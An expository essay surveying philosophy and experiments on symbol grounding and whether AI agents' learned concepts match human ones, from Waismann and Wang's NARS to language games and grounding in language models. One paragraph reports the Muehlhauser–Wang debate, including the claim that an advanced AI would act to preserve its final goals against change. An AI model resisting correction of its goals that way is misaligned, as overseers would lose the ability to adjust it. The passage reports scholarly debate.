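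Defenders of *natural kinds* think some words avoid this problem. According to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold, and scientists can discover what that nature is. Waismann had also used gold as an example, imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side on whether nature has such kinds, but they note that people classify things for many purposes besides science, as when a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if natural kinds exist, they offer little help with the concepts used in driving. Traffic lights are artefacts, and being a pedestrian depends on what a person is doing on the road, so there is no hidden nature for science to find.

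A more damaging criticism, made in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), is that Waismann didn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A red light in thick fog is a problem of knowledge, because the light is red whether or not the camera detects it. More training images of fog might help. The signal on the lorry is a problem of meaning, because the intended concept doesn't yet determine whether it counts.

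An agent can't learn an answer from experience if no answer exists. Shapiro and Roberts say that people in such cases decide one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". The agent then has to learn what they decided. Until they decide, the agent can't get the intended concept wrong, but it can still do something dangerous, such as braking hard on a motorway behind the lorry.

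### Family resemblance and typicality

Waismann had read drafts of Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners and opponents, but patience has no opponent, and a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall has no winner. He found only overlapping similarities, like the build, features and gait that recur among members of a family. This *family resemblance* supports the first premise without the giant cat example, because existing games are already counterexamples to the obvious definitions.

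In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. She and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of items in categories such as fruit and furniture. Hardly any attributes applied to every item in a category, and the items people rated most typical shared the most attributes with the others.

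Typicality ratings alone don't show that a category has no definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd". The attribute lists are better evidence, but people may also use features they don't think to list.

For an agent with a camera, the case for the first premise doesn't depend on this research. Suppose everyone agreed to define a red light as a junction traffic signal whose red lamp is lit. The same lamp produces different pixel values at noon, at dusk and through a wet windscreen, and a brake light may produce almost the same values as the lamp. So even an exact verbal definition doesn't specify which sensor readings count as a red light.

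However, a trained network is a definition in terms of sensor readings, because it is a formula, with millions of numbers in it, that gives an answer for every possible image. The first premise is therefore plausible only as a claim about definitions that people can write and understand. A network's definition has none of the gaps Waismann described, but nobody has checked its answers in the cases where a written definition would have a gap.

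### The case from robotics

Dorffner and Prem (1993), in *Connectionism, Symbol Grounding, and Autonomous Agents*, made an early version of the argument for robots. They recall that robot builders had worked as if someone would soon invent a device to turn the physical world into clear symbolic descriptions. When programmers tried to specify exactly which objects the world contains and what physical characteristics they have, they covered only a few aspects of a small set of objects.

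Dorffner and Prem allowed that a hand-built system might be possible. They considered an objection from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that if someone copied all of one agent's mental states into another, the second agent would work without any history of its own. They agreed, as long as the copy included the sensors and the pathways from the sensors to the concepts. The first agent developed those pathways through experience, but an agent that got them some other way wouldn't need that experience. In practice, though, they knew of no method for building the pathways in detail that didn't rely largely on trial and error, and they thought the burden of proof now lay with anyone who expected to find one.

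Dorffner and Prem recommended connecting a neural network to the world only through raw sensor input and motor output, and letting it organise its own concepts as it acts. Later experimenters have built robots that form categories in roughly this way. The designer still chooses the initial wiring, which Dorffner and Prem compare to the innate structures that evolution produces. They admit in a footnote that finding the right wiring might be harder than designing the agent explicitly.

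Engineers have since largely given up writing definitions of visual categories by hand, much as Dorffner and Prem would have advised. But a carmaker can train a network on labelled images, freeze its weights and copy them into every car it sells. None of those cars learned the concept by driving, and the concept stays the same until the maker changes it. The failure of handwritten definitions is therefore a good reason to learn categories from examples, but it does not show that each agent needs its own experience or must keep learning once it is in use.

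Dorffner and Prem also deny that training guarantees a match with our concepts. A robot trained to use words as people do may not always use them that way. They imagine a household robot that keeps bumping into the kitchen table. When its owner asks where it is, the robot answers with its symbol for the bathroom, perhaps because the two rooms produce similar sensor readings. Dorffner and Prem rely on Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein, in which no fact inside a speaker guarantees what she means by a word, and we can only go by her behaviour.

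If Kripke's Wittgenstein is right, the same is true of people. Nobody can guarantee that a newly qualified driver will keep using "red light" as her examiner does, but we still give her a licence. She has a record of correct use, and a robot can have one too.

### Experience-grounded semantics

The computer scientist Pei Wang developed a formal theory in which meanings change with experience. His program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is designed on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge, time or memory. Logicians usually give symbols meaning by mapping them to things in a described world, and the mapping stays the same whatever the system learns. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, objects that such a mapping covers what the symbols mean to us but not what they mean to the system. He instead defines both meaning and truth by the system's experience.

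The basic statement in NARS has the form *S* → *P*, which means roughly that *S* is a kind of *P*. A term's meaning consists of its relations to the more specific terms that fall under it and the more general terms it falls under. Wang calls these two groups of terms its extension and its intension, respectively, so his "extension" is a collection of terms inside the system rather than a set of things in the world. The term "bird" has no meaning in NARS until the system receives a statement about birds.

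Statements are true to a degree, which depends on the evidence. Known instances of *S* count in favour of *S* → *P* if they are also instances of *P*, and against it if they aren't. (The properties of *P* count as evidence in a similar way, depending on whether *S* shares them.) If *w*<sup>+</sup> is the amount of favourable evidence and *w* is the total, then

*f* = *w*<sup>+</sup>/*w*  and  *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*).

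The frequency *f* is the proportion of the evidence that is favourable. The confidence *c* compares the evidence so far with a constant amount of future evidence, *k*, which is 1 by default.

Suppose a robot has learned to recognise fire engines by their ladders and sirens. Nine of the first ten it meets are red. It then moves to a region where many fire engines are yellow, and 45 of the next 90 are red, which makes 54 out of 100. Its judgement that fire engines are red things changes as follows:

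| Evidence so far | Frequency *f* | Confidence *c* | Possible values of *f* after one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 red out of 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 0.82 or 0.91 |
| 54 red out of 100 | 54/100 = 0.54 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 | 0.53 or 0.54 |

NARS can get the second row without recounting the fire engines. With *k* = 1, the amount of evidence behind a judgement is *c*/(1 − *c*), so the system can calculate that the old judgement rests on 10 cases and the new one on 90. Its revision rule weights the judgements by these numbers: *f* = (0.90 × 10 + 0.50 × 90)/100 = 0.54.

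On Wang's theory, the meaning of "fire engine" has changed. Being red was a strong part of it and is now a weak part, and the system assigns more confidence to the weak connection than it ever did to the strong one. Meanings can also change without new evidence, because NARS never has time to use all its information about a term and instead uses whatever seems most useful and relevant to the task.

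But the set of things the robot calls fire engines hasn't changed. It recognised the yellow ones by their ladders and sirens, so it could count them as evidence and revise a belief about fire engines. If it had used colour to recognise fire engines, it might have rejected the yellow ones, and learning about them would then have changed the concept's extension in the ordinary sense. Wang's theory counts both kinds of change as changes of meaning, but only the second matters to a designer who wants a symbol to apply to the right things.

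High confidence also doesn't mean that a judgement is reliable in new places. The gap between the two possible values in each row of the table is 1 − *c*, so *c* measures how little the next case can move the frequency, not how similar the next town will be to the last one. If the robot moves again and meets 100 fire engines that are all yellow, *f* falls to 0.27 and *c* rises above 0.99, although the right frequency for that town is zero. Wang acknowledges this. He says that an adaptive system acts as if the future will resemble the past, and that this is rational even though its individual conclusions are often wrong.

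Wang also doesn't expect a system's concepts to match ours exactly, because its experience differs from ours. As people and machines communicate, they come to use a term in more similar ways. In the meantime, only an observer who knows more than the system can say that one of its well-supported beliefs is false. Likewise, only such an observer can say that one of its categories is wrong, because the intended concept plays no part in Wang's definition of meaning.

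### What Wang concludes about guarantees

*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records a disagreement about whether designers can make an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe by giving it carefully chosen goals. Wang thinks they can't, because an adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, which no designer can fully control. He compares demanding such a guarantee to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied AGI safety, replies that an advanced system would have reasons to preserve its final goals even while its other goals changed. This dispute is about how revision affects goals, but two of Wang's other arguments apply directly to concepts.

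Wang argues that even a system with the right goals can cause harm through ignorance in a new situation. He adds that better logic or probability theory wouldn't change this, because people can prove theorems but not empirical conclusions. The claim that `red_light` picks out red lights is an empirical conclusion, so by this reasoning nobody can prove it. But Wang also says that empirical conclusions can have strong evidential support. A statistical bound on a concept's error rate is support of this kind, so his argument rules out an unconditional proof but not weaker guarantees.

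The other argument is that if designers fix a system's goals, knowledge, resources and everything else that affects its behaviour, they may get guaranteed safety, but the system will no longer be intelligent and will be like an ordinary computer. This may be true of a whole agent, since Wang defines intelligence as adaptation. But designers can fix one part of an agent and let the rest adapt. A car's red-light detector, for example, can work like an ordinary computer because it doesn't need to be intelligent in Wang's sense.

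### Claims of a formal limit

Two papers from 2025 go further than Wang and claim to prove that no system's grounding can be complete. The earlier one, *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Liu, 2025), describes a symbolic language as a set of symbols *S*, a function *D* that lists the symbols in each symbol's definition, and a *grounding set* *G* of symbols that get their meaning from outside the language. *C*(*s*) contains the symbol *s*, the symbols in its definition, the symbols in their definitions, and so on. A symbol *s* is *groundable* if *C*(*s*) ∩ *G* ≠ ∅, meaning that *C*(*s*) contains at least one symbol from *G*.

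Liu calls a system "purely symbolic" if *G* is empty. Nothing overlaps with an empty set, so no symbol in such a system is groundable. This result follows directly from the definitions and is essentially Harnad's Chinese/Chinese dictionary in mathematical notation. It can't apply to an agent whose sensors ground even one symbol.

Liu then argues that a purely symbolic system that can express arithmetic cannot consistently and completely determine which of its own sentences are groundable. The proof uses a technique from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to construct a sentence *P* that is equivalent to "*P* is not groundable". But the question is trivial in this system because none of its sentences are groundable, so *P* is true, provable and ungroundable. Liu finds it paradoxical that a system should prove a sentence that is meaningless by its own definitions. But every sentence the system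 can prove, including 1 + 1 = 2, is meaningless by those definitions.

Liu's proof of another theorem has a gap. The theorem might seem to apply to agents with sensors, because it covers systems with a finite, non-empty grounding set and concludes that such a system can always prove some sentence that its grounding set cannot ground. Liu constructs a similar self-referential sentence and argues that it can't be groundable, because the system would then prove its negation. This leads to a contradiction only if every groundable sentence is true, which the definition doesn't require. "Horses are reptiles", for example, connects to the world through grounded words, and a consistent system can prove that it is false. Even if someone repaired the proof, the theorem would concern an odd sentence about the system itself and would imply nothing about pedestrians.

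Liu also argues, correctly, that a system cannot deduce new external information from what it already has, so robots get it through sensors such as cameras. Liu's final theorem is that adding a fixed learning algorithm only produces a larger closed system, because the initial rules completely determine its behaviour. But behaviour also depends on sensor input, as when a thermostat with fixed rules responds to the temperature of the room.

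The other paper, *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Liu, 2025), treats a world as a string of binary digits and defines grounding as compression. A system grounds a world if a short program can reproduce the world with the system's help. For any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. Almost every possible world is therefore random, and no system can ground it. But images of the roads a car drives on are full of regularities that random strings lack, and a network can learn from the images only because of those regularities.

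Liu also uses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that a string is too complex to compress beyond a certain point. To ground a world in Liu's sense, a system instead has to find a shorter description, and it can show that it has succeeded by producing one. A car doesn't need the shortest possible description of a road, although Liu is right that no algorithm can find the shortest description of every string.

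Liu accepts that a system can get the information it needs "through observation or learning". If so, the results do not count against an agent that observes and learns. They also do not show whether its concepts are the intended ones. In the earlier paper, the faulty car's `red_light` would count as grounded if it belonged to *G*, no matter what made it switch on.

### Innate concepts

Human infants provide evidence against the claim that every agent must learn its categories from its own experience. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with some core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. In a 1983 experiment, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards, the infants looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at a single long one. Infants tend to look longer at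 what is new to them, so they had probably seen the two visible ends as parts of one object.

Four-month-olds have already had time to learn a lot, and newborns in a later study by Alan Slater and colleagues showed the opposite preference. The evidence from chicks is cleaner. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara let newly hatched chicks imprint on a partly hidden triangle. The chicks later preferred a whole triangle, which they had never seen before, to one with a piece missing.

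Susan Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), agrees that infants have innate ways of picking out objects and agents, but argues that children later develop concepts, such as those of fractions and density, that they couldn't have expressed with the ones they started with. An artificial agent could likewise start with a built-in concept of a solid object that persists when hidden, and learn from examples what a red light is, which nobody thinks infants are born knowing.

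This reply refutes only part of the argument. A chick doesn't learn its concept of an object, but the concept came from a very long process of trial and error among its ancestors, so the chick is no evidence that people could write the concept down in advance. Innate concepts can also be wrong. Goslings inherit a tendency to follow a conspicuous moving thing they see soon after hatching. This is usually their mother, but the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him.

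### A guarantee over a bounded set of situations

The goslings' rule works well as long as they hatch in a nest with their mother nearby. Designers can likewise limit a guarantee to certain conditions. Shapiro and Roberts say we make terms precise enough for our purposes, even if some open texture remains. Ogleznev says a description can be complete in one context, although there will always be another in which it isn't. Even Wang thinks it is efficient to treat mature, stable knowledge as a fixed subsystem within a system that otherwise keeps learning, as we do with mathematics.

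The designers of a tram that runs on one line with a known set of signals can train a red-light detector, freeze it, and test that version in the conditions found on the line. They don't need to specify what the detector should do on Mars. If the line gets a new kind of signal, they can train a new version and test it before the tram uses it. The concept changes, as it must according to the argument, but every version in service has passed its tests. If the tram revised its detector while running, the detector would be harder to vouch for, because the tests would have been done on an earlier version.

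The bounds are hard to state. If the guarantee covers "normal weather" or "ordinary traffic", the agent has to recognise those conditions, and both phrases have as much open texture as "red light". Designers can avoid some of this problem by choosing limits that a car can check without interpreting images, such as staying inside a mapped district and below 30 kilometres an hour. But neither limit would keep a lorry carrying a lit traffic signal out of the district, so the designers also need to estimate how often something like that appears on those roads.

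## Experiments in which agents form their own concepts

Dorffner and Prem wanted robots to organise their own concepts by acting in the world. Researchers have since built many agents that start without categories, or without any link between words and things, and learn them through training. Most of these agents become good at their task. Whether their concepts resemble ours has to be measured separately, and not every experiment does this.

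### One round of a language game

Luc Steels, the roboticist who declared in 2008 that the grounding problem had been solved, studied agents that build a vocabulary by playing *language games*, in which two agents use words to reach a shared goal, such as drawing attention to an object. In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) simulated a language game about coloured chips, which they call the guessing game.

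The agents begin with no categories and no words. A colour reaches an agent as a point *x* with three coordinates, for lightness, red–green and yellow–blue. Each category is a small network of units, and each unit responds most strongly to one particular colour *m*. The response of unit *j* is

*z<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ((*x<sub>i</sub>* − *m<sub>ji</sub>*)/σ)²),

where σ sets how slowly the response fades for colours further from *m*. The category's total response is the weighted sum *y*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>z<sub>j</sub>*(*x*), and the agent puts a colour in whichever category responds most. One round goes as follows:

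1. Both agents see the same four chips. Only the speaker knows which chip is the topic. Suppose it is a red one.
2. The speaker looks for a category that contains the red chip and none of the other three. If it has no such category, the round fails and the speaker adjusts its categories.
3. The speaker says the word it links most strongly to that category. If it has no word, it joins random syllables into a new one, such as "wabado", and gives the link a strength of 0.5.
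4. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the round fails and the speaker points to the red chip. The hearer finds or creates a category that singles out this chip, and links "wabado" to it with a strength of 0.5.
5. If the hearer does know the word, it takes the category it links most strongly to "wabado" and points to the chip that activates this category most.
6. If that chip is the topic, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links by 0.1. If it isn't, both weaken the link by 0.1, and the speaker points to the topic so that the hearer can correct itself.

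Strengths run from 0 to 1, so the rules quickly eliminate rival words. Suppose a hearer links both "wabado" and "bolima" to its category for red, each with a strength of 0.5. After five successful rounds of hearing "wabado", that link is at 1 and the link to "bolima" is at 0. The agent will now say "wabado" when it speaks, which gives the word more chances to succeed with others, and the population settles on a shared vocabulary without anyone choosing it.

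### What the colour study compared

Steels and Belpaeme compared individual learning, genetic evolution and learning through language to find out what makes agents form the same colour categories. They took their colours from measurements of 1,269 Munsell chips, a standard set that anthropologists also use to study colour words.

The agents that learned alone only practised singling out one chip from four. Success strengthened the category they had used. After a failure, an agent either created a new category or extended an existing one, and unused categories slowly faded. Ten agents played a series of 1,000 such games, and their success rate rose to almost 100%, but they developed different categories. Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, which is zero when the sets are identical. In five populations that differed only in their random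 starting point, the distance was between 9.2 and 9.8 for agents in the same population and between 10.1 and 11.3 for agents in different populations.

In the genetic version, agents were born with fixed categories. The more successful half of each generation survived, and each survivor left one mutated copy. These populations also became good at telling chips apart, and the distance within a population fell to 0.40 or less, because the genes of the most successful agents spread to everyone. Across populations it was between 3.7 and 6.3, because each population had evolved a different solution. The evolving populations also adapted much more slowly than the learners. When the researchers added four colours to a simple environment, the learners recovered within about two dozen games, while the evolving populations needed about 20 generations.

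The guessing game lets communication change the categories. An agent strengthens a category that leads to a successful round, and corrects both the category and the word if the hearer points to the wrong chip. Agents that learned this way developed more similar categories than agents that learned alone, though never identical ones. The colours in these runs had no natural clusters, so the agreement must have come from communication. In other runs, Steels and Belpaeme used colours from real scenes. The statistics of the scenes limited which categories formed, but the researchers doubted that these statistics alone could explain why the agents' categories were similar.

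These distances compare agents with each other rather than with people, but they are still relevant to whether agents' categories match human ones. Populations with the same colour vision, learning rules and chips arrived at different categories, so at most one of them could have matched the colour terms of English exactly. People also differ from each other. Steels and Belpaeme cite evidence that colour words around the world tend to cluster near the colours English speakers name, but also evidence that the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea divide colours quite differently. In a commentary titled *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, the psychologist Kimberly Jameson objected that the study leaves out much of the variation in how individual people categorise colour. The study's agents all have the same colour vision, which makes agreement easier to reach.

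### Steels's claim to have solved the problem

*The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) bases its claim on this colour study and similar experiments with humanoid robots. Steels calls a symbol grounded if a method, such as a classifier working on camera data, can decide whether its concept fits an object. By this definition, the robot Shakey already used grounded symbols in the early 1970s, when it could obey a command to approach the big pyramid in the next room. Steels doesn't count Shakey as a solution, because its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. He also rejects supervised learning, because a human picks the examples and supplies the words.

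His own agents invent their words and form the categories behind them. He proposed their success in the games as an objective test. Agents with uncoordinated words and categories would succeed only by chance, but his came to succeed in almost every game.

This is an achievement on Steels's definition, whether or not one accepts Müller's complaint that the programmers defined success. But the test detects a mismatch only when it makes the game fail. If the hearer's "wabado" covers orange as well as red, the hearer will still point to the right chip whenever there is no orange one on the table. A more varied set of chips would expose the difference, and Steels describes using this effect to steer his robots. When the researchers put out only shades of blue, the robots developed very fine distinctions among blues.

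Colour may also be an unusually easy case. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, wrote that the colour simulations had the right components but put them together wrongly. He objected that colour categories are unrepresentative of categories in general, and that language does more than name things. An agent in the colour study receives each colour as three coordinates that already place similar colours close together. No one has comparable coordinates that place all pedestrians close together and all statues far from them. Another commentary, *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005), pointed out that the guessing game models fast word learning, whereas children learn colour words slowly. It recommended a model in which the learner works out a word's meaning by comparing several situations.

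### Agents that agree with each other but not with us

Later researchers replaced colour chips with photographs. In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained two neural networks, a Sender and a Receiver, to play a similar game with pictures of things such as beavers and bayonets. The Sender sees two pictures, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol. The Receiver sees the same two pictures in random order and has to choose the target. Both get a reward if the Receiver chooses correctly.

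In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt this game to find out what the symbols meant. They used 463 concepts with 100 training photographs each, and let the agents choose from 100 symbols. The agents received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers rather than as raw pixels. A separate network, which other researchers had trained to recognise labelled objects, produced these lists, so information about the kind of object was available to the agents from the start.

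Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the agents' internal representations by calculating how similar each pair of photographs was inside the Sender and inside the Receiver, then correlating the two sets of similarities. Across 96 successful training runs, the correlation between Sender and Receiver averaged 0.98, while the correlation between either agent and the original input was only 0.33. The two agents' similarities had come to match each other almost perfectly while moving away from those in the input. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the Sender, and the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

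In a harder version of the game, the two agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, so the Sender might have to signal "beaver" while looking at a beaver that the Receiver couldn't see. Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested both sets of agents on random noise, with no objects in it at all:

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
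| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents that had learned to name kinds of object should have scored about 50% on noise, the same as guessing, but they scored 95% and 87%. A rule such as "the target is the brighter one" would explain this, because it works for any two images that both agents can see. The researchers couldn't identify the actual features, but they found evidence of a relative rule. When they swapped the target in a pair of noise images, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. If each of the 100 symbols stood for a fixed kind of image, two random images would share a symbol at least 1% of the time, and probably much more often.

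Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents weren't capturing the concepts at all, which seems too strong for the harder game. An agent can't score 83% on photographs its partner hasn't seen unless it uses something that two pictures of beavers tend to share. In that game, the Sender also represented pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, as somewhat more alike than they were in the input. But only 19 of the 100 training runs succeeded, and even in those runs the agents organised the photographs very differently from the network that supplied their input.

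The agents that scored 100% met Steels's criterion for solving the problem. His own agents could hardly have learned a relative rule, because he built them to sort each colour into a category before naming it. The photograph agents had no such restriction, and the reward did not favour our concepts over a simpler rule.

The study can't show how communication affects perception, because the network that processed the photographs never changed. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes this criticism of such models in general. It instead systematically varies the agents' visual processing to relate differences in what the agents see to differences in the languages they develop.

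### Symbol emergence in robots

Robotics researchers took up the problem under the name *symbol emergence*. They wanted robots to form categories from several senses and to learn language through contact with things and people. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) surveys this research. In one line of work, Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and Naoto Iwahashi had a robot look at objects, grasp them and shake them. A statistical model then grouped the objects by how they looked, felt and sounded, without any labels. The groups were similar to those that people made. Touch and sound help because many human categories of household objects depend on how the objects behave when handled.

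Ten years after Steels's announcement, researchers in this field did not consider the problem solved. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues wrote in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) that methods for robustly forming symbol systems from the bottom up "are still missing", after several decades of work on robots that explore by themselves.

Tadahiro Taniguchi has since developed a game that does without Steels's feedback. In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, which he and colleagues presented in 2022, two agents look at the same object from different positions. Each forms its own internal state *z* for what it sees. The speaker proposes a name *s*′, and the listener, whose current name for the object is *s*, accepts the proposal with probability

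min(1, *P*(*z* | *s*′)/*P*(*z* | *s*)).

If the listener's internal state is half as likely under the new name as under the old one, the listener accepts the new name half the time. If the state is at least as likely under the new name, the listener always accepts it. No one corrects or rewards the agents, who only need to be attending to the same thing.

This acceptance rule comes from a standard statistical method. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that repeated rounds draw names from the same distribution that a single observer would calculate from both agents' data, even though neither agent can look inside the other. They tested the game on images of handwritten digits and of fruit. The agents formed categories and came to share names for them, and exchanging names improved the categories each agent had formed alone. Taniguchi's *collective predictive coding* hypothesis extends the idea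 to a whole language, which it treats as the outcome of many people making this kind of inference together.

The proof is about agreement between the agents' names and their combined data, given the statistical model the designers chose. It doesn't guarantee that the names will follow human categories. They probably will for digits, because people designed digits to look different. Two kinds of mushroom that look and feel alike could get the same name, even if one of them is poisonous.

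### Learning words from one child's recordings

Children hear a language, so they don't have to invent one. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how much a fairly generic neural network could learn from what one child saw and heard. The boy wore a camera on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained the network on 61 hours of the recordings, as still frames paired with transcripts of what people said to him at the same moment.

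One part of the network converts a frame into a vector, and another converts an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a frame and the utterance paired with it closer together, and moves the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The vector for a word such as "ball" can then end up near the vectors for pictures of balls, even though parents often mention balls that are out of view and talk about other things while a ball is in sight.

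To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures and counted how often the right picture's vector was closest to the word's. On frames from the child's recordings, covering 22 concepts, it chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test. On new pictures of isolated objects from 64 categories, the child's network was right only about 35% of the time.

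The 62% is impressive as evidence about learning, since the network had so little data and no built-in knowledge of objects. But it is well below what an engineer would need from `red_light`, because the network would choose the wrong picture for a named object more than a third of the time, even in the child's own home. The drop to 35% also suggests that some of its concepts relied on particular toys and rooms, as expected with data from a single child.

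In a 2025 paper, Xueyi Ke and colleagues labelled individual units inside the trained network by the pictures that activated them most. They found units for objects whose names were not in the network's vocabulary, and could use these units to recognise such objects in new pictures. The network had therefore formed some visual concepts that resembled ours without having words for them. The test with words and pictures could not have revealed these concepts.

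### How a language model links speech to a scene

Vong and colleagues trained their network specifically to match words with pictures. Wu and colleagues, who found the middle-layer attention heads described earlier, studied models that only learn to predict the next word.

Their main test uses CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcribers also noted what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. Wu and colleagues gave each word two separate forms, a *scene token* for these notes and a *speech token* for the conversation. The two forms of "book" are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, so any link between them has to come from the training data.

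The researchers trained small models from scratch on these transcripts and repeated each experiment with 5 random seeds. For the test, they chose 100 common nouns and used another language model to help write 10 short contexts for each. In one context, the child has asked for a new book, according to the scene notes. The child then says "I love this", and the model predicts the next word. The control version replaces the book in the scene notes with something else, such as a toy, but the researchers still measure the probability of the spoken word "book".

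They report *surprisal*, *s* = −log *P*, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability. For a noun *v*, the *grounding information gain* is

*G*(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*u*≠*v*</sub> [*s*(*v*<sub>speech</sub> | *c<sub>n</sub>*(*u*<sub>scene</sub>)) − *s*(*v*<sub>speech</sub> | *c<sub>n</sub>*(*v*<sub>scene</sub>))].

Here *c<sub>n</sub>*(*u*<sub>scene</sub>) is the *n*th context with the noun *u* in its scene notes, *N* is 10, and *M* is 99 because each of the other nouns is used as the wrong noun. Suppose the model gives "book" an 8% probability when the notes mention a book and 2% when they mention a toy. That comparison adds log(0.08/0.02) = log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the scene made no difference, the gain would be zero.

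The gain grew during training in Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, which processes text through a running internal state. It hardly grew in LSTMs, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the compression, which prevents an LSTM from retrieving a particular earlier word by its content.

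The models might simply have learned which tokens often appear near each other. To test this, the researchers counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both forms of each noun, and used the logarithm of this count to predict the noun's gain. The count became a better predictor early in training, then a worse one even as the gain kept rising. A simple count therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although subtler statistics of the text might.

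Next they looked for the mechanism in a 12-layer Transformer. They classed an attention head as an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its measured influence on the prediction ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken noun. The model had almost none after 500 training steps, but by step 20,000 it had an average of nearly seven per context, mostly in layers 7 and 8. Disabling these heads raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer left it at 4.76. With natural logarithms, the rise means that the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half.

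The researchers had selected these heads for their apparent influence on the prediction, so it isn't surprising that disabling them did harm. The test was still useful because apparent influence can mislead, as another group of heads shows. Disabling the *gather heads*, which bring information from earlier words to the scene token, did no harm. The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the aggregate heads to get from a scene token to its spoken counterpart.

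The scene tokens in this test are words that a human transcriber wrote. The transcriber saw the book, while the model received a token for "book" and learned to predict another token for "book". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one can naturally view this experiment as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols connect to one another, and describe it as a proxy for grounding. Rapaport's worry about a widening circle of symbols applies directly to it.

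They therefore repeated the experiment with images. The model received photographs together with conversations about them, and DINOv2, a vision network trained only on images, converted the photographs into vectors. No text had shaped those vectors, so a link between them and words had to form in the language model. For the control condition, the researchers used an image generator to paint over the object in question. The gain again rose during training, though it was smaller. They also looked for aggregate heads, this time requiring at least 70% or 90% of a head's image-to-text influence to come from the part of the picture that contained the object:

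| Test | Untouched | Random heads disabled | Aggregate heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text scenes, step 20,000 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Images, step 300,000, 70% threshold | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |
| Images, step 300,000, 90% threshold | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

The image results are less clear, because disabling random heads also did some damage. Disabling the aggregate heads still did more, which extends the finding from links between words to links between pictures and words. However, a surprisal of 7.69 means that the model typically gave the object's name a probability of about 1 in 2,200. This may be partly because people often answer "What is it?" with "it's a" before the noun. Even so, the score shows only that seeing the object made its name more likely, not that the model would name it correctly. Wu and colleagues also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized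 model that takes images and text, but did not test them systematically by disabling them.

A positive gain also doesn't show that a word has the right extension. "Cup" and "glass" are both among the 100 nouns in the text test. If a model treated a glass in the scene as a cup, one of the 99 comparisons for "cup" would drop to zero, and the average would barely change. Researchers would have to examine the pairs separately to find confusions like this.

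### Whether separately trained models converge

If there were one natural way to represent the world, any sufficiently capable model might learn it, and human concepts might be close to it too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects evidence that models trained separately on text, images and sound share a structure. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the pattern of similarities inside one system with the pattern inside another, as Bouchacourt and Baroni did.

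If two patterns of similarity are enough alike, a computer can match the items in them without being told which correspond. Schnaus and colleagues tried to pair ten groups of images with the right ten words using only the similarities within a vision model and those within a language model, and in a small test they reached up to 100% accuracy. A classifier built on this method got 51.1% on a standard set of ten image categories, where guessing would get 10%. Du and colleagues had people and AI models repeatedly pick the odd one out from sets of objects. The dimensions that explained the models' choices were often ones people could interpret, such as whether something is an animal.

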